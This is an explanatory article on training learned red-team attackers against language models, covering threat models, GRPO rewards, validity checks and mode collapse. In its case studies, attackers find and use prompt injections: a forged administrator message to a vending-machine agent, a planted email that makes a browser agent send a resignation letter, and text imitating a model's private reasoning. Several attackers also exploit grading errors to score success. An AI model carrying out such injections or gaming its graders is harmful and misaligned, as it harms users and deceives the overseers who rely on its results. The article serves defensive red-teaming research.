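# Shaping automated red-team attackers to stay within realistic threat models

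## What is a learned attacker, and what makes a threat model realistic?

Red teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to the 1960s, when the United States military used it in Cold War simulations to anticipate Soviet threats. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have since adopted it. Their red teamers write inputs that might lead a model to insult someone, leak private data or help with a crime. Many models now also work as agents, which read web pages and email and act through software tools. Red teamers try to make these agents follow a stranger's instructions.

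A *learned attacker* is a language model that does this work in place of a person. Developers train it, usually by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward), to write inputs that make another model fail. The model under attack is called the *target*, or the *defender* when developers are training it to resist. The failures the attacker finds depend on what its trainers reward and what they let it access. If they choose poorly, it may find failures that are genuine but all alike, or failures that nobody outside the company could cause.

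### Why developers automated red teaming

People wrote the first red-team attacks. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) released 38,961 of these human-written attacks, made on language models of up to 52 billion parameters. But people are expensive, and they miss things. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse, but missed the kind that hostile users used to provoke Tay into sending racist tweets to more than 50,000 followers.

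In their alternative, one language model wrote test questions, the target answered them, and a classifier flagged the offensive answers. Both the questioner and the target were versions of Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. Given only the heading of a list of questions to ask someone, the questioner produced half a million questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. A different check on the same replies found 1,709 that repeated passages of training data. The failures also went beyond those people already knew about. Of the 100 noun phrases most likely to mark a reply as offensive, 37 were absent from a comparable dataset built by paid human adversaries.

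Perez and colleagues then trained the questioner by reinforcement learning, giving it more reward the more offensive the classifier rated the chatbot's reply. In the most aggressive setting, over 40% of its questions drew offensive replies. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because the model had converged on asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. This narrowing onto a few attacks that earn high reward is called *mode collapse*, and it has been a recurring problem with learned attackers since then.

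The case for automating red teaming has strengthened as models have become more capable. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) still rated human red teamers as the best source of attacks tailored to a particular defence, but too expensive to use at scale. By July 2026, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, had trained an attacker with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent production models. On scenarios from a 2025 red-teaming competition, this attacker found more working attacks than the human contestants had, though people may still think of kinds of attack that it misses.

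### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Learned attackers mostly target two kinds of failure. The first is the *jailbreak*, a user's input that gets a model to give help its rules forbid. For example, a model trained never to reveal how detective novels end might give away an ending when a user asks for a bedtime story in which a retired inspector remembers the case. The jailbreaks that worry developers work the same way, but they get the model to help with weapons or malware.

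A *prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow instructions from a source with no authority to give them. It is *direct* when the user types it. In one training exercise that Wallace and colleagues describe, a system message (the standing instructions from whoever runs the application) tells the model to keep a PIN secret, and the attacker, writing as the user, has to get it out. The PIN is worthless, but getting it means that a user has overruled the operator. An injection is *indirect* when it sits in content that an agent reads. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes attackers trained to write indirect injections with deliberately silly goals, such as getting a model to urge daily exercise on a user who asked about something else.

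Jailbreaks and direct injections overlap. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, treats both as attacks by the system's main user, and one input can be both. Indirect injection is more clearly a separate problem. The user is usually the victim, and *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the target cannot solve the problem by refusing. It has to ignore the planted instruction and still read the rest of the page, which the user's task depends on.

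### One training step

Suppose the attacker receives the exercise goal again, and the target is an agent about to read a web page. The attacker writes four candidate passages. The trainers put each passage into its own copy of the page, and the target reads each copy and writes an answer to its user. A *judge*, the program or model that decides whether an attack succeeded, scores each answer. Beutel and colleagues used a language model as the judge and gave it a yes-or-no question, in this case whether the text urges daily exercise. If the first two passages work and the last two do not, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0.

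Most of the recent attackers turn such rewards into learning by *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. Each attack gets an *advantage*, which compares it with the others written for the same goal:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attack $i$, $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. In the example the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update makes every word of the two successful passages somewhat more probable and every word of the two failures somewhat less probable. Over many goals and steps, the attacker becomes more likely to write the kinds of passages that have succeeded.

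If only one of the four passages had worked, its advantage would have been +1.73 and that of each failure −0.58, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If none had worked, every advantage would be zero and the attacker would learn nothing. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such a group silent. When each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and a group has $G$ attempts, the chance that the group is silent, because all its attempts succeed or all fail, is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. They were writing about mathematics problems, but the same formula applies to attackers. If one attempt in twenty succeeds against a target, two thirds of all groups of eight teach the attacker nothing, so the training signal is weakest against the targets most worth breaking. This may be why *Heads of Security* (2026), which trained a small open model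 with eight attacks per goal, set each attacker against an easier second target alongside the main one.

The formula doesn't take into account how an attack worked, so if the two successful passages use the same trick, the trick gets reinforced twice. Designers who want anything besides success have to build it into the reward or add it as a separate term. *Learning to Inject* (2026), for instance, bases part of an injection's reward on whether the user's own task still gets done. Wallace and colleagues put a *validity check* before the reward, and an attack that breaks the rules of the exercise earns zero however well it works.

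The oldest of these additions is the *KL penalty*, named after Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Trainers keep a frozen copy of the model that the attacker started from and compare the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next word. The penalty grows as the attacker moves away from the starting model. Since the starting model writes ordinary prose in many styles, the penalty keeps the attacker's writing closer to ordinary prose and slows its loss of variety. Perez and colleagues tried several penalty strengths. The weakest produced the "invisible" attacker, and the strongest produced questions about as difficult and varied as those of paid human adversaries.

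In GRPO the penalty normally sits in the training loss beside the advantage, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, and trainers can choose its weight. *PISmith* (2026), an attacker for testing injection defences, starts from a version of GRPO that includes the penalty, while *Heads of Security* sets its coefficient to zero. The penalty applies only to wording, so it doesn't stop an attacker from putting fluent text where no outsider could have placed it.

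### The four parts of a threat model

A *threat model* states what adversaries want, what they know, what they can alter and what resources they have. It therefore determines where an outsider could place an attack. The literature usually divides threat models into three parts, which *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) lists as knowledge, capabilities and goal. For learned attackers, it is useful to add budget as a fourth, because training can allow an amount of trial and error that few real adversaries could afford.

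Consider a shopkeeper who sells kettles and controls one web page, which other people's shopping agents will read.

- **Goal.** The agent should tell its user that this shop's kettle is the best, whatever the other pages say.
- **Knowledge.** The shopkeeper knows that agents visit the page and can guess which companies make them. The system message, the user's exact request and the model's internal weights are all out of sight.
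- **Access.** The shopkeeper can change the text of that one page, a power that NIST files under "resource control". The other search results, the format in which the search tool returns them and the user's own message are beyond reach. With an ordinary account the shopkeeper can also send the same agent to a test page and read its answer.
- **Budget.** This is the price of the account, some evenings, and however many odd-looking tests the provider tolerates before it closes the account.

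A jailbreaker would fill in the four parts differently. In the threat model of *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, the adversary writes the whole prompt and may have the model's weights, but cannot retrain the model or write the opening words of its reply.

Attackers usually train under easier conditions than the shopkeeper faces. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to the target: everything inside it, its output with the probability of each word, or its output alone. The shopkeeper is at the third level. GPT-Red often trained at the second, and it typically also saw the user's latest message, which the owner of a web page would not see. Wallace and colleagues present their threat model as realistic, and it strictly limits what the attacker may edit (a single tool response, or a few unprivileged files), but it is lenient about what the attacker may know.

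There is good reason to allow a simulated attacker a lot of computing power. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assume a large computing budget because they want to learn whether a defence works at all, and they would not call a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in a day. Once a working attack is published, the next shopkeeper can also simply paste it in. Extra access is harder to justify, since no amount of computing lets the owner of one page rewrite the user's message without a separate break-in.

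An attack on OpenAI's office vending machine, which an AI agent runs as a small business over Slack, shows how the parts can combine. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red then got the real machine to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. Its message included made-up details identifying the sender as a trusted administrator. A customer could have typed the same message, but would not have had the simulation.

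The attacker's budget also changes what a success rate means. The *attack success rate* (ASR), as defined by He and colleagues, is the share of attacked runs in which the injected task gets done. For one of their experiments, Wallace and colleagues instead count the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt works. If an attack has a 5% chance of succeeding on each independent try and the attacker gets twenty tries, its ASR is 5% by the first measure and 64% by the second.

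### Four things "realistic" can mean

A threat model determines whether an adversary could carry out an attack. When people call an attack realistic, they often mean something else, and each meaning requires different methods.

| Property | Meaning | What could reward or check it |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | An adversary within the threat model could put this text where it has to go | Rules on position, format and length, with no reward for an attack that breaks them |
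| Natural | The text reads like something a person would write | A KL penalty, or a score for how probable a language model finds the text |
| Hard to detect | The user, a filter or a monitoring system does not notice it | A detector inside the training loop, with reward for getting past it |
| Typical | Real adversaries do this sort of thing | Comparison with records of real attacks |

Perez and colleagues asked for well-formed natural language so that their tests would represent failures users might actually encounter. This makes sense for a chatbot that insults people during small talk, because ordinary users trigger the insults with ordinary sentences. Beutel and colleagues applied the same standard to adversaries. They set aside the near-nonsense strings that optimization programs append to requests, because they thought real users, even hostile ones, would be unlikely to write them.

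Even if that is so, an attack can be feasible without being natural or typical. The shopkeeper can paste nonsense into a page as easily as a sentence. Computing the string requires access to a model's internals, but NIST notes that strings computed on openly available models can also work on closed ones. So a developer who rewards only natural text will miss some feasible attacks.

A filter for improbable text can catch nonsense. Fluent writing gets past that filter but may still be caught in other ways. For example, a polite, grammatical sentence asking every AI reader to praise the kettle reads naturally, but anyone who looks at the page will see its purpose.

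The widest gap is between what attackers could feasibly do and what they typically do. According to *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a threat model defines a hypothetical attacker, who may have no bearing on real ones. NIST reports a case in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. They identified 100 that someone had altered to deceive the detector by cropping, masking or blurring images. None of the alterations used the optimization methods common in the research literature. The detector was an image classifier, not an agent, so this is weak evidence about what people now plant in web pages to attack agents. But it suggests that an attacker trained to be typical would have used fairly simple methods. A developer deciding what to patch this week might want that attacker, while one preparing for adversaries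 who change their methods once the easy ones fail needs an attacker that covers the wider range of feasible attacks.

None of the four properties concerns variety. Perez and colleagues' most successful attacker almost always asked the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible. Anyone can ask that question, it reads naturally, no filter would stop it, and bored users very likely do ask it.

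## How is an attacker held to what a real adversary could do?

An agent's run consists of messages, tool outputs and files, and a training program can alter any part of it. An attacker with the same freedom could earn reward by rewriting the user's request, or by forging a reply in a format that no real search tool produces, without finding anything an outsider could use. Wallace and colleagues regard this as cheating and designed GPT-Red's training not to reward it.

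### What GPT-Red may change

The trainers choose the slot for the attack before GPT-Red writes it. The slot might be the body of one email, the text of one website, the description of a calendar event, or the output of one function that reads outside content. If the defender is making slides, GPT-Red may add or alter a few minor files, such as downloaded market reports, but not AGENTS.md, where users leave standing instructions for a coding agent. When the defender works from screenshots, the slot is a fixed region of the page, such as a banner advertisement or a comment block. In direct injection exercises, GPT-Red writes a single message that ranks below the instructions it has to break.

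GPT-Red saves its attack in a file, and the training program copies the contents into the slot. This setup enforces most rules about position, because the attacker can't write anywhere else. Rules about the slot's contents have to be enforced separately. In some exercises the trainers cap the attack's length or require it to fit the tool's schema, the fixed set of fields in which the tool returns its results. If GPT-Red replaces an image that the user's question depends on, the new image must also keep the facts and figures needed for the answer.

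Ordinary code checks some of these rules and a language model checks others. The checks run after GPT-Red submits its final attack, and an attack that fails them earns zero. Wallace and colleagues assessed the checks qualitatively and judged them highly effective, but they don't report how many invalid attacks pass. That figure would be useful because reinforcement learning reinforces whatever earns reward, so attacks that exploit even a narrow gap in the checks can become a large share of the total.

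Jailbreaks need other checks, because users can type anything and their text isn't confined to a particular slot. In these exercises, GPT-Red's reward rises as the defender's answer gets closer to the most harmful answer possible. An attacker could exploit this by pasting harmful text into its own message and asking for a translation. The answer would score as harmful even though it gave the user nothing new. Wallace and colleagues therefore reject attacks that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for a superficial change to it.

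They also reject attacks that do not resemble plausible user conversations. This rule tests whether an attack is natural, not whether it is feasible, so it excludes some messages that a hostile user could send.

An attack can also obey every rule and still count as a success only because of a grading error. In one exercise, the system message banned emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the grading code would count the Chinese characters as a violation. Any user could send that message, and it breaks no rule on position, length or format. Wallace and colleagues describe such tricks as common among their attackers. A validity check therefore has to examine the reported success as well as the attack.

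### Why invalid attacks earn zero

A trainer could subtract a penalty from an invalid attack's reward instead of cancelling the reward. This works much worse under GRPO, the method used to train most of the recent attackers. Suppose the attacker writes four attacks for one goal. One succeeds within the rules, one succeeds by breaking them, and two fail.

| Attack | Reward with cancellation | Advantage | Reward with a penalty of 0.3 | Advantage |
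|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid success | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.31 |
| Invalid success | 0 | −0.58 | 0.7 | +0.63 |
| Failure | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.97 |
| Failure | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.97 |

Even with the penalty, the rule-breaking attack scores above the group's average reward of 0.425, so the update makes that attack more likely. Its advantage in this group would turn negative only if the penalty exceeded two thirds.

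Even a penalty of 0.9 would fail in a group where the invalid attack is the only success. Its reward would be just 0.1, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion, so its advantage would be +1.73, the same as a lone valid success would get. Most attempts against a hard target fail, so a success is usually the only one in its group, and the attacker would learn the invalid attack almost as if there were no penalty. A penalty above 1 would discourage the invalid attack, but it would also give each of the three failures an advantage of +0.58, reinforcing attacks that don't work.

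With cancellation, all four rewards in such a group are zero, so the attacker learns nothing from the group. It can learn that the trick is forbidden only from groups in which a valid attack also succeeds.

### What GPT-Red gets that an outsider would not

Before submitting an attack, GPT-Red sends a draft to the defender through a tool, reads the result, edits the draft and tries again, up to a limit. The tool can return the defender's whole run, comments from judge models and, often, the probability of each word the defender wrote.

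Seeing the target's output probabilities helps an attacker tell which failed attempts came closer to working. Suppose a change of wording raises the chance that the target outputs the command the attacker wants from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred. The target will almost certainly still ignore the injection, so an attacker without the probabilities would see two identical failures, while an attacker with them would know that it was getting closer. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes an attack that works only from the text that the target generates.

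OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an earlier attacker with unusually broad access to its target, the agent in OpenAI's Atlas web browser. After each trial, the attacker received the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outside users, as well as its actions.

Repeated trials also give an attacker an advantage. In one logged run, GPT-Red wrote a short program that sent several versions of a message to the defender five times each. Four versions fooled the defender every time and another only once, and GPT-Red submitted one of the four. In a different exercise, it found a secret four-digit PIN by splitting the remaining possibilities at each step. Even simple halving would find any of the 10,000 possible PINs in at most 14 questions.

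Wallace and colleagues also tested how much this kind of practice helps a model not specially trained to attack. With the same number of queries, the model broke more scenarios when it revised its attack based on earlier results than when it made independent attempts, and the gap was widest when it had many queries.

Real adversaries can retry too, but each failure may expose them. VentureBeat reports February 2026 figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If each attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight would have been enough to reach 79%. Some scenarios must therefore be much harder to attack than others, and nobody can calculate the rate for a persistent attacker from the rate for one attempt.

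Newer models have much lower attack success rates. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a general test by the security firm Gray Swan. These tests cover different settings from the Opus 4.6 test, so they do not measure the improvement directly.

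Simulated targets also tend to lack the defences around a deployed agent, which may include classifiers that scan incoming text, limits on its tools, and a rule that it must ask the user before doing anything important. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out such defences inflates the success rates in their automated test of indirect injections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 likewise includes agent tests run without the safeguards that the company uses in production. For Opus 4.6, safeguards reduced the attack success rate at 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

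In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) saw a much larger drop. They took injections that had worked against an unprotected agent and replayed each one once, unchanged, after adding a defence around the same model. Across 351 scenarios, only 7.7%, 2.6% and 8.3% of the injections worked again against the three defences tested. These rates are minimums, because an attacker who adapted to the defences would do better. The defences also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed by 18 to 32 percentage points.

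### AutoPI and AutoInject

AutoPI, Damianakis and Psounis's attacker, looks for as many kinds of injection as possible. AutoInject, the attacker in *Learning to Inject*, trains a small model to write an ending for a planted instruction. AutoPI, AutoInject and GPT-Red all run under different assumptions.

| | GPT-Red | AutoPI | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it writes | One tool response, or a few unprivileged files | A short text for the places that the benchmark leaves open | An ending for a fixed instruction |
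| What it knows beforehand | Usually the latest user message and the original content of the slot | The user's task | The user's task |
| What it learns from a trial | The defender's run, and often word probabilities | Success or failure, and a transcript without hidden reasoning | Success or failure, and optionally whether the user's task got done |
| Trials | A limited number | Up to 529 per scenario in its full search | 260 per scenario |

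Damianakis and Psounis call their threat model "deliberately permissive". They point out that a real attacker rarely knows the deployment and risks discovery with every failed attempt, so their results favour the attacker. They also warn that the results are neither an estimate of real-world risk nor an upper bound on it. AutoPI changes only the wording of its text. It does not choose where or when to plant that text, or run the optimization programs that produce near-nonsense strings. An adversary who did these things might succeed where AutoPI failed.

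AutoInject needs much less feedback. The only signal it requires is whether the agent carried out the planted instruction, which an adversary can often observe, for example when an email arrives. An optional second signal, whether the agent also completed the user's own task, is one an adversary usually can't see. *Learning to Inject* treats that signal as realistic for attackers who practise in their own environment and for developers who test their own products. AutoInject is still less restricted than it may look, because it has access to the user's request and runs 260 trials against it, which most web-page owners could not do.

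### How generous should the rules be?

Damianakis and Psounis defend permissive testing on the ground that robustness is a worst-case property. An attacker needs only one technique that works, so a test that leaves some techniques out can make a model look safer than it is. They express this as an inequality. Let $R_c$ be the share of scenarios in which the target survives the best attacker who uses only techniques of class $c$. If a test covers the classes in $S$, and $\mathcal{C}$ contains all the classes there are, then

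$$\min_{c \in S} R_c \;\ge\; \min_{c \in \mathcal{C}} R_c$$

The left side is the robustness measured by the test, and the right side is the target's actual robustness. They are equal only if the test includes the weakest class.

An attacker who is free to try everything can still miss a model's weakest point. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind result for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Given 150 attempts, an attacker who could adapt freely failed to break the model in 60% of scenarios. The model held out in just 36% of them against an attacker who could use only text that imitates a new turn in the conversation. More options would never hurt a perfect searcher, but real searchers are far from perfect, and generous feedback makes up for some of what they miss.

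OpenAI gave its Atlas attacker the agent's private reasoning to improve the odds of finding attacks before outsiders do. One attack the attacker found used an email planted in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Anyone with the address can send an email, so the weakness was real even though the attacker found it using access that outsiders lack.

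Giving an attacker generous access may also lead to attacks that outsiders would have found anyway. GPT-Red learned to write text that the defender mistakes for its own private reasoning. Wallace and colleagues note that other researchers working at the same time discovered the same kind of attack.

*Learning to Inject* argues for tighter assumptions. It criticizes RL-Hammer, another attacker trained by reinforcement learning, for placing a weaker second model in the target's environment so that the attacker succeeds more often and has more to learn from. Outsiders rarely have that kind of access to the system they attack. The paper also considers the evolutionary search that Nasr and colleagues used too generous to the attacker for indirect injection, because the attacker sees everything the target writes.

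When an automated attacker finds failures that no real adversary could cause, engineers spend time on them that they could have spent on real weaknesses. Training a defender to resist forged user messages would teach it to treat its real user's messages as suspect, which would make it less useful without protecting anyone. A high attack success rate that includes such failures will also mislead anyone who reads it as the probability that a real attack would succeed.

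Much of this disagreement disappears if we separate what an attacker uses to find an attack from what someone needs to carry it out. Private reasoning, word probabilities and free retries help with the search, but the finished attack may work without any of them. An attack that relies on editing the user's message, however, can't be carried out without permission to edit it. GPT-Red's rules follow this division fairly closely.

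Knowledge of the user's request fits the division less well, because it can end up in the text of the attack. If the shopkeeper writes the page around one visitor's exact question about quiet kettles, it might fool only that visitor's agent. An attacker that sees the question during training can come to depend on details that a real shopkeeper would never learn.

For training a defender or looking for weaknesses to patch, it makes sense to let the attacker search freely but strictly limit where it can place an attack, because the developer wants to find every attack that an outsider could carry out, including those no outsider has thought of yet. AutoPI's rules suit models that already resist the standard attacks, when the question is whether any technique still works.

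Estimating the danger to users requires a stricter test, in which the attacker can't see the user's request, gets only as many attempts as a provider would probably tolerate, and faces every production safeguard. Testers would also need to know how often people try such attacks, which a success rate doesn't measure.

### Does the attack work without the extra help?

Researchers can test how much an attack depends on generous access by developing it with that access and then running it without. *Learning to Inject* reports such an experiment with AutoInject, which first developed its attack text against GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, on five tasks in a simulated banking application. The researchers then tried the text, unchanged, on other models with one planted goal and 16 different user requests. It worked in 45.0% of runs on GPT-4o-mini, but in only 7.9% on GPT-4.1-nano and 1.7% on Gemini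 2.5 Flash.

When AutoInject could optimise its attacks against GPT-4.1-nano itself, it succeeded in 98% of the banking scenarios. The comparison with the transfer test is rough, because that test used a single planted goal, but it suggests that most of the attack's effectiveness against GPT-4.1-nano came from optimising against it directly.

In a second transfer test, on eight scenarios from several applications, the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash in 55.8% of runs, a very different figure from the first test's. But the agent completed the user's own task in only 6.7% of runs, compared with 50% without an attack. A user whose agent keeps failing may well investigate, so an attacker would have trouble using these attacks for long without being noticed.

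GPT-Red's attack on the office vending machine transferred to a live system much better. According to OpenAI's announcement, the simulation that GPT-Red practised on closely mirrors the real deployment, and GPT-Red could see which tools the simulated agent called. Although it had incomplete knowledge of the underlying model and the surrounding software, it achieved all three of its goals on the real machine after trying many messages in the simulation.

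This attack may have carried over when so many of AutoInject's did not because the simulation closely matched the real system. AutoInject's text was developed against one model and had to work on another, while GPT-Red practised on a copy of the system it later attacked. An outsider without such a copy would have had to build one, or practise on the live system and risk being noticed.

The test covers one machine and three goals, and Wallace and colleagues do not report whether any messages failed on the live agent before the attack worked. The test is still better evidence of a real weakness than a success rate in simulation, because the attack worked on a system that was running a business. OpenAI disclosed the vulnerabilities, and in July 2026 new safeguards for the machine were in testing.

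## Why does an attacker rewarded only for success repeat itself?

An attacker can stay within its threat model and still send the same message thousands of times. If its reward depends only on whether each attack works, it gets no more reward for finding a second working attack than for repeating the first.

### Why one attack is enough

Suppose an attacker has two techniques against some target. One succeeds 90% of the time and the other 80%. If the attacker splits its attempts evenly, its expected reward per attempt is 0.85. If it drops the weaker technique, the figure rises to 0.90. In general, an attacker that uses technique $k$ with probability $q_k$, and succeeds with it at rate $s_k$, has an expected reward of

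$$\sum_k q_k s_k \;\le\; \max_k s_k$$

The left side is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the largest of the rates it averages. The attacker can therefore always reach the maximum with one technique, and if one technique is strictly better than the rest, using any other lowers the expected reward.

A pass-or-fail reward doesn't penalize an attacker for varying its successful attacks, but it doesn't encourage variety either. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that infinitely many models share the top score under such a reward. One always produces the same successful output, and another spreads its probability over all successful outputs.

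Luck in the early groups can then tip the attacker towards one technique, and this preference is hard to undo. If the attacker uses that technique 99% of the time, only 8% of groups of eight attacks include the other technique. The attacker then gets almost no evidence about the other technique, even if the target changes and that technique becomes better.

### What a KL penalty changes

The KL penalty holds the attacker near its starting model, which gives it some reason to stay varied. With the penalty, trainers maximize

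$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi$ is the attacker, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r(y)$ is the expected reward of attack $y$, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The best possible attacker under this objective is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. Adding a little probability to attack $y$ gains $r(y)$ in reward and costs $\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right)$ in penalty. At the optimum the difference must be the same for every attack, since otherwise the attacker could do better by moving probability from one attack to another. Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives the exponential. Physicists know this as the Boltzmann distribution, as *Exponential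 families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes, and $\beta$ plays the part of temperature. The lower it is, the more the probability gathers on whatever earns the highest reward.

To compare two attacks, divide one probability by the other, so that $Z$ cancels. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) uses the resulting ratio to explain why image generators lose variety:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

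We can treat the two techniques as two attacks that the starting model is equally likely to write. Their success rates differ by 0.1, so the ratio is $e^{0.1/\beta}$.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Stronger to weaker technique | Share of the weaker | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 47.5% | 85.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 26.9% | 87.3% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 to 1 | 11.9% | 88.8% |
| 0.01 | about 22,000 to 1 | 0.005% | 90.0% |

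Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the success rate by less than three percentage points, and the second technique all but disappears.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws a more reassuring conclusion from the same formula. The exponential is never zero, so the best attacker gives some probability to everything the starting model could write, and in that sense it can't collapse. This is true but of little use to a red team, because at odds of 22,000 to 1, a developer who sampled a thousand attacks would have less than a 5% chance of seeing the second technique even once.

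A strong penalty also makes it hard to learn attacks that the starting model rarely uses, because the formula multiplies the probability that model gave each attack. Suppose the starting model uses the best technique only 1% of the time, and that technique's reward is 0.1 higher than any other's. At $\beta = 0.1$ its share rises to just 2.7%, so the attacker hardly learns it. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) gives a bound for how small $\beta$ must be before the best strategy takes over. That bound guarantees the rare technique 99% of the output once $\beta$ falls to about 0.011. A trainer who wants the attacker to discover an unusual technique therefore has to weaken the penalty, but a weak penalty lets that technique crowd out the rest. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the goal of maximizing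 expected reward, and argues that the KL penalty only counteracts it and needs careful tuning.

### How far to trust the formula

The example is idealized, and its most important assumption concerns what "succeeds 90% of the time" means. A technique covers many different texts, so the figure could mean that each text works on 90% of tries because the target's answers vary, or that 90% of the texts always work and the rest never do.

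The 22,000-to-1 ratio applies to the first case. In the second, every text has a reward of exactly 1 or 0, and as $\beta$ shrinks the optimum approaches the starting model with its failures removed, which Dymetman calls the *filtered model*. The two techniques would then appear in the ratio 90 to 80, or about 1.1 to 1, however small $\beta$ became. Most real targets probably fall between the two cases.

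In theory, a weak penalty and a consistent target should leave an attacker nearly as varied as it began. Dymetman argues that this fails in practice because a neural network usually can't represent the filtered model exactly. Training can only approximate it, and when $\beta$ is small, training favors an approximation with fewer failures over one with more variety.

Dymetman's toy example has five possible outputs, three of them successful. One candidate model nearly matches the filtered mix and succeeds 93% of the time. The other puts 88% of its probability on a single output and succeeds 98% of the time. With these numbers, the narrow candidate scores higher whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.06.

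GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation before applying the penalty, so a weight of 0.01 in a GRPO run isn't the $\beta$ of the formula. Training also stops well before any optimum. The formula explains which way an attacker will drift, but it can't predict how far a particular run will go.

### Early attackers that collapsed

Perez and colleagues' "invisible" attacker had at least found a question that worked, but Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) saw a worse outcome in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*. They trained GPT-2-large, a small early language model, to write prompts that would make the larger GPT-2-xl produce toxic text. With their full reward, which included a term for variety within each batch, about 31% of the target's completions were toxic, compared with under 1% when it wrote without a prompt.

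Without the variety term, the attacker produced near-nonsense prompts made up almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of the completions was toxic. In a second experiment, the attacker tried to draw false statements from a version of GPT-3. Without the variety term, it wrote exactly the same prompt in 61 of 100 samples.

Reward maximization alone can't explain why an attacker settles on prompts that never succeed. Such an attacker probably narrowed its range of prompts before it found one that worked. A variety term can therefore help an attacker find its first success as well as later ones. Casper and colleagues still saw some collapse with this term.

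### A recent measurement

Tava (2026) tracked the narrowing in much more detail in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft. The attacker's prompt included a harmful request but no list of strategies, and its reward was 1 if a classifier judged the attack successful and 0 otherwise.

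In each round, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 requests and learned from the results using GRPO, then repeated both steps. The defender then trained to refuse attacks that had succeeded. Tava also changed the training procedure to reduce known faults of GRPO, including a bias towards long outputs. Each of three runs lasted 12 rounds.

To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other requests after every update. A text encoder turned each attack into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. If $d_b$ is the average distance between the attacks written for request $b$, diversity retention is

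$$\text{retention} = \frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{trained attacker})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{untrained attacker})}$$

A retention of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as before training. Tava decided in advance to count a run as narrowed if retention and its whole 95% confidence interval fell below 0.75 while the attacker remained effective. All three runs met this test at round 12.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
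|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retention, round 12 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Retention among attacks of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First-attempt success, before training | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| First-attempt success, round 12 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Hypothetical framing, share of successes at the last update | 79% | 63% | 32% |

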